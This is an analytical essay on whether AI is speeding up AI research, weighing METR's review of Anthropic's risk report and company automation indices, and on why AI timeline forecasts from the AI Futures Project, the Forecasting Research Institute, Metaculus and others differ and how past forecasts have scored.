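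The inference depends on new code being as useful and concise as old code, which is doubtful when writing code takes almost no effort. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

A broader measure is Anthropic's index of who does its AI research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of the work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and needed no supervision, the pace of research would rise by about 35%, but supervision takes time.

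In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

These companies choose the definitions, collect the data and benefit from appearing to lead. Their staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company framed them. METR's trial of programmers also showed that people judge their own speed badly.

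### From "not yet" to roughly two

Anthropic's public claims about the overall pace were more modest. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

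According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration in AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

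The best evidence on the pace is still METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or the index could understate how good Anthropic's models are, because they may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

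METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it considers this very uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Better human ideas or more staff could still have contributed, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

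Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says this is double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, their answers would be consistent with a twofold pace. Someone who is 12 times as fast at half a job and no faster at the rest finishes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and a company's research also has to wait for experiments.

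METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute would be a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's findings but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He defends the company's redactions partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster.

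### Naam's reading of the same charts

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress, and superhuman ability in fields where a computer can check the answers, but no runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's data on real research tasks. Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the models had an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, with July about the same as the average. He compares this with a time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he estimates from its score on Epoch's index. Automated research would require AI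 to string together many tasks that each take people weeks or months. Naam also notes that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

Naam is right that work inside the companies is much harder than the benchmarks, and he concedes that the two sets of tasks aren't equivalent. But low autonomy is poor evidence about the rate of change. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, even though its 80% horizon was nearly flat for much of that time. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. METR's later finding weakens Naam's case a little further because it suggests that AI can speed up the work considerably while people still direct it, though the finding doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

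The economist Tom Cunningham and others take a position between Naam's and the fastest forecasts. They think the feedback is strengthening but isn't yet self-sustaining. If the share of work that AI does instantly rises from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, the pace of progress rises from 2 times the old rate to 2.5 and then 3.3. But this acceleration happens because people keep handing over more tasks. If the share stayed at 70% and r were below 1, progress would start to slow again.

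### How automation can hide in a straight line

AI could do a growing share of research without speeding up progress, because the extra work may only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Suppose each year's gain of 15 points takes 50% more research than the last, while the number of researchers grows by 20% a year. If AI does the remaining work, its share of the research rises every year, but the annual gain stays at 15 points.

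| Year | Research needed for 15 points | Human researchers | Output per researcher with AI | Gain with AI | Gain without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 1.25 | 15 points | 12 points |
| 2 | 225 | 144 | 1.56 | 15 points | 9.6 points |
| 3 | 338 | 173 | 1.95 | 15 points | 7.7 points |

By year 3, AI has almost doubled each researcher's output, yet the trend is perfectly straight. A sceptic who says progress hasn't accelerated and an Anthropic employee who says AI has transformed the work would both have a fair point. Epoch's nearly straight public series since 2024 is therefore equally weak evidence for or against automation. The same line would also appear if AI contributed nothing and problems weren't getting harder.

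To tell these cases apart, someone has to measure how difficult research has become. A laboratory could have some teams work without AI on a random selection of projects and compare their progress with that of teams using AI and the same chips, but few companies would accept the lost time.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic's internal index about three months ahead of its old trend, and the next model returned to the old pace. Wiblin attributes the jump to the model's unusually large size. Todd, in his review of three months of results, warned that a single strong data point might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that couldn't continue. The other explanation is that AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

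A larger model should give a fixed lead over the old trend, while faster research should give a lead that grows over time. The table compares a one-time jump worth three extra months of progress with a pace 1.9 times as fast, based on an assumed old pace of 15 points a year.

| Time since the change began | Lead over the old trend from a larger model | Lead from faster research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
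| 6 months | 3.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 12 months | 3.8 points | 13.5 points |

After three months, nobody could have told the explanations apart. Progress then returned to its old pace, which favoured the larger model as the explanation. METR's data also includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. As Zvi argues, they are evidence against that explanation, though outsiders can't examine them.

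The two explanations could both be true. A larger model can cause the first jump and then, as a better research assistant, speed up work on later models. This would fit METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It would also explain why the faster pace appeared after a pause.

The two explanations, faster research and larger model size, make different predictions about smaller models. If research is faster, models trained with the same amount of compute should improve more each year than they did in the past. If size was the main cause, their rate of improvement should be unchanged, apart from what small models learn by imitating the large one. OpenAI's proposal that developers publish their models' perplexity would help distinguish these explanations if developers also published the training compute, because readers could then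 separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

Claude Fable 5.2's score fits the faster pace, but early 2027 will provide a better test than one score, because Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January. Until that run finishes, Anthropic will presumably have no larger new model to raise its index. The index should gain about 7 or 8 points over six months if model size explains the speed-up, and about 14 if faster research does. Analysts would need to date each model by the end of its training, because a model finished in October but released during the test would otherwise look like new progress.

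## How forecasts differ and how they have scored

Prominent forecasts of very advanced AI now range from 2027 to 2050. Each date depends on which trend the forecaster extends, what curve they use to extend it and what event they count as arrival. A modest change to any of these can move the date by a year or more.

A simple model from the AI Futures Project shows how this works. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. They start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and has to reach U, and if u − 1 doubles every d months, then

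months until arrival = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at arrival and a doubling time of five months. These inputs give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows replaces one input with another figure from the same post.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at arrival | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
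| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (trend in staff surveys) | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (their full model) | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, and METR thinks its own range is too low. Two forecasters with the same assumptions about the future would get dates 20 months apart if one used the Anthropic estimate and the other used METR's.

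### Four forecasts of different events

The project's latest forecast is for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. All of them now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

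Most of the team's methods extend a recent trend. Extending AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, in a straight line puts the milestone in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude automates gives late 2027. The team also ran a larger simulation many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in these runs was February 2027, and it moved later when the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

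*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks about two sets of tests. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives his own distribution, based partly on how much other experts disagree.

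| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Method | Median or chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Trends and simulation | Probably 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | Survey | 2050 |
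| The institute's superforecasters | The same | The same | Survey | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes several tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | None | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, which must also control a robot that assembles a model car | None | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | None | Judgement | 2038 |

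The experts' median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, so the forecast implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

### How much of the gap is definition

The same group of forecasters gives different dates when the event is defined differently. Metaculus' two dates are four years apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a much larger gap from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the definition fixed, changing the question's wording moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

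People's forecasts of the same event show how their beliefs differ. In August, the three AI Futures authors used the same definition, condition and basic model of the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

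Their medians are about two years apart, but the dates by which they are 90% sure it will have happened differ by 40 years. They agree that it could happen very soon but disagree about how long it could take if it doesn't.

Differing definitions explain very little of the 20-year gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder to build than AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional. Some of the gap exists because the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown, and some because the experts answered about six months before METR's report. The rest comes from disagreement about the trend.

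Wiblin thinks four open questions divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. The questions are how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, whether current training methods can produce original insight and the ability to learn from few examples, how far training on code carries over to messier work, and how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

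METR's report hasn't settled these questions, even among people who accept it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the redacted report "is missing too much".

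### Base rates against trends in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the clearest comparison between forecasting from base rates and forecasting from trends. For four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They finished on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, later fed their answers into an Epoch AI model that uses trends in compute and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

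| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% | roughly 140% to 240% |
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) | – |
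| Median date for transformative AI in Epoch's model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 | – |

The later spending estimates come from dividing two estimates of yearly growth in training compute, 3.6-fold and fivefold, by the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. Epoch's range was also far too low, though much closer than the others.

The tournament's spending forecasts were averages up to 2050, so a few years of fast growth don't by themselves refute them. But a $60 million run in 2023, growing at the lower of the two later estimates, would cost about $850 million in 2026. The superforecasters' $35 million, growing at 11% a year, would reach only about $530 million by 2050.

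They had reasons for caution. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and some forecasters thought developers were running short of text. The main evidence on algorithms was the OpenAI image-recognition study that Davidson also used for his base rates. That study implied gains of about 1.7-fold a year, and one team warned that such rates "usually revert to the mean". Both groups' ranges lie at or below the measured pace, so they were predicting that the trend would slow.

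Different inputs to the model explain less than half of the disagreement about transformative AI. The model gave a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch's default inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs, but the superforecasters said 3.75% when asked directly. Most of the gap therefore came from doubts about the model or about whether such AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, which was how the survey defined transformative AI. The experts also gave a lower figure when asked directly, 16% compared with the 65% the model produced from their inputs.

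Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked against results. According to the institute's 2025 review, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to models scoring as well as they did by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and AI experts had given it 21.4%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to this happening by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

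### The parameter that misled Bio Anchors

Trend-based forecasts have missed too. In her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says he thinks the method held up surprisingly well but the date now looks about twenty years too late.

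Drawing on a review by John Crox, Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch later estimated about 200%. Alexander describes the gap AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. The table below reproduces the effect, with the growth Cotra expected in the first row and Epoch's data in the last.

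| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain in algorithms | Combined growth | Years to close a trillion-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes most of the error. Cotra had relied mainly on the same image-recognition study as the tournament and then adjusted its figure down. She said she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of all her inputs. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slowest on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

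When Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for its most important inputs.

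### Reports that progress had slowed

In November 2024, Bloomberg ran the headline "OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". His claim about pretraining has held up fairly well, judging by the long stall in OpenAI's perplexity figures. But the broader conclusion that AI was stalling was wrong, because progress had already sped up with the first reasoning models.

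METR's time horizon doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, so GPT-5's release in August 2025 wasn't a sign of slower progress. Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" when it came out, and the first two words may be fair.

That autumn, many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or could learn continually, as people do. Wiblin points out that Claude Opus 4.5 made agents useful to programmers within about two months, without visible progress on either supposed obstacle. The S-curve forecast of February 2026 also did poorly.

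### AI 2027 and the dates that moved later

Forecasters who expected acceleration were also wrong about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%, and the project's August review put it at 70% to 90%.

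The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come about 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay them further, before counting any speed-up from automated research.

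They graded their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging every prediction separately gives 75% instead of 65%, and the median is 84%. The year in the title was never a shared best guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says it was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

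The project's November forecast suggests the opposite. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress as much as the scenario expected it to five months from now. The project's own model badly underestimated this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong, but such a surprising result is also a reason to suspect the measurement. METR's estimate for all developers together was only 1.4-fold, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.3-fold. Naam's figures from real research work are another reason for caution.

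Expected dates can move later even while AI improves quickly. In 2025 Metaculus users expected general AI around 2030, but by July 2026 their median was October 2032. Epoch's index kept rising at its usual pace over roughly the same period. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, largely because he and his colleagues corrected or rebuilt their models.

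Even progress that is exactly on trend can push a forecast date back. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of an acceleration that brings AGI in 2028 and a 60% chance of steady progress that brings it in 2034. The average date is mid-2031. A year of steady results then lowers the chance of acceleration to 10%, and the average moves to mid-2033. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a similar update. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and when it didn't come he lowered his odds that AI research would be fully automated before 2028.

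Forecast dates can move earlier just as quickly. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027.

### What these scores can support

Since 2022, forecasts that existing trends would roughly continue have predicted measurable progress better than forecasts of a slowdown or a sharp acceleration. The superforecasters predicted too little progress, *AI 2027* predicted too much for 2025, and Epoch's straight line since September 2024 has been about right. That is a reason to start from the trend when forecasting next year's benchmark scores.

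The forecasting record is weak evidence about anything further ahead, because there are few predictions and they aren't independent. Bio Anchors and the tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress relied on the same image-recognition study, so their failures aren't fully independent. The claims of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025 came partly from the same critics. Five independent coin tosses would all favour a given side by luck only 3% of the time. If the five are really two tosses counted several times, the chance is 25%.

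Writers also choose famous predictions after they know the results. A fairer test would use a rule fixed in advance to score every forecast that a group published in a given year.

None of these results shows who is right about general AI. Superforecasters could greatly underestimate AI's progress on mathematics tests and still be right that explosive economic growth by 2070 is unlikely, because such growth also depends on factories, laws and what people choose to buy. Most of the important forecasts cannot be scored yet. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that period has another year left.

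### A wide range still needs a centre

Ord thinks people should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between early and late dates. He argues that nobody can be confident in their own view when so many well-informed people disagree. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to a hundred years.

Ord adds that even forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions. In the forecast he discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after about 2050. He put a 28% chance on arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later terms. A minister who hears only "2030" would plan for one of these cases and neglect the others.

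A wide distribution also changes which projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, so he thinks many slow projects are still worthwhile.

The usual reply is that people with a wide range still need a central estimate. Someone could accept a range of many decades and still think there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, in which case the book keeps only half its value for them. If a quicker project offers 60% of the book's full value, that person should choose the quicker project and Ord should write the book, although both have broad timelines. A range of three to a hundred years is also very hard to prove wrong, so a planner learns little from its width.

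Ord's argument from disagreement doesn't settle where a forecast should be centred either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each expert deserves. It also implies that the centre should move when the experts' forecasts do. Ord wrote before METR's report, and at least six of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since moved to earlier dates. People who follow his method should probably move earlier too, but by less than those six, who were all reacting to the same partly redacted report.
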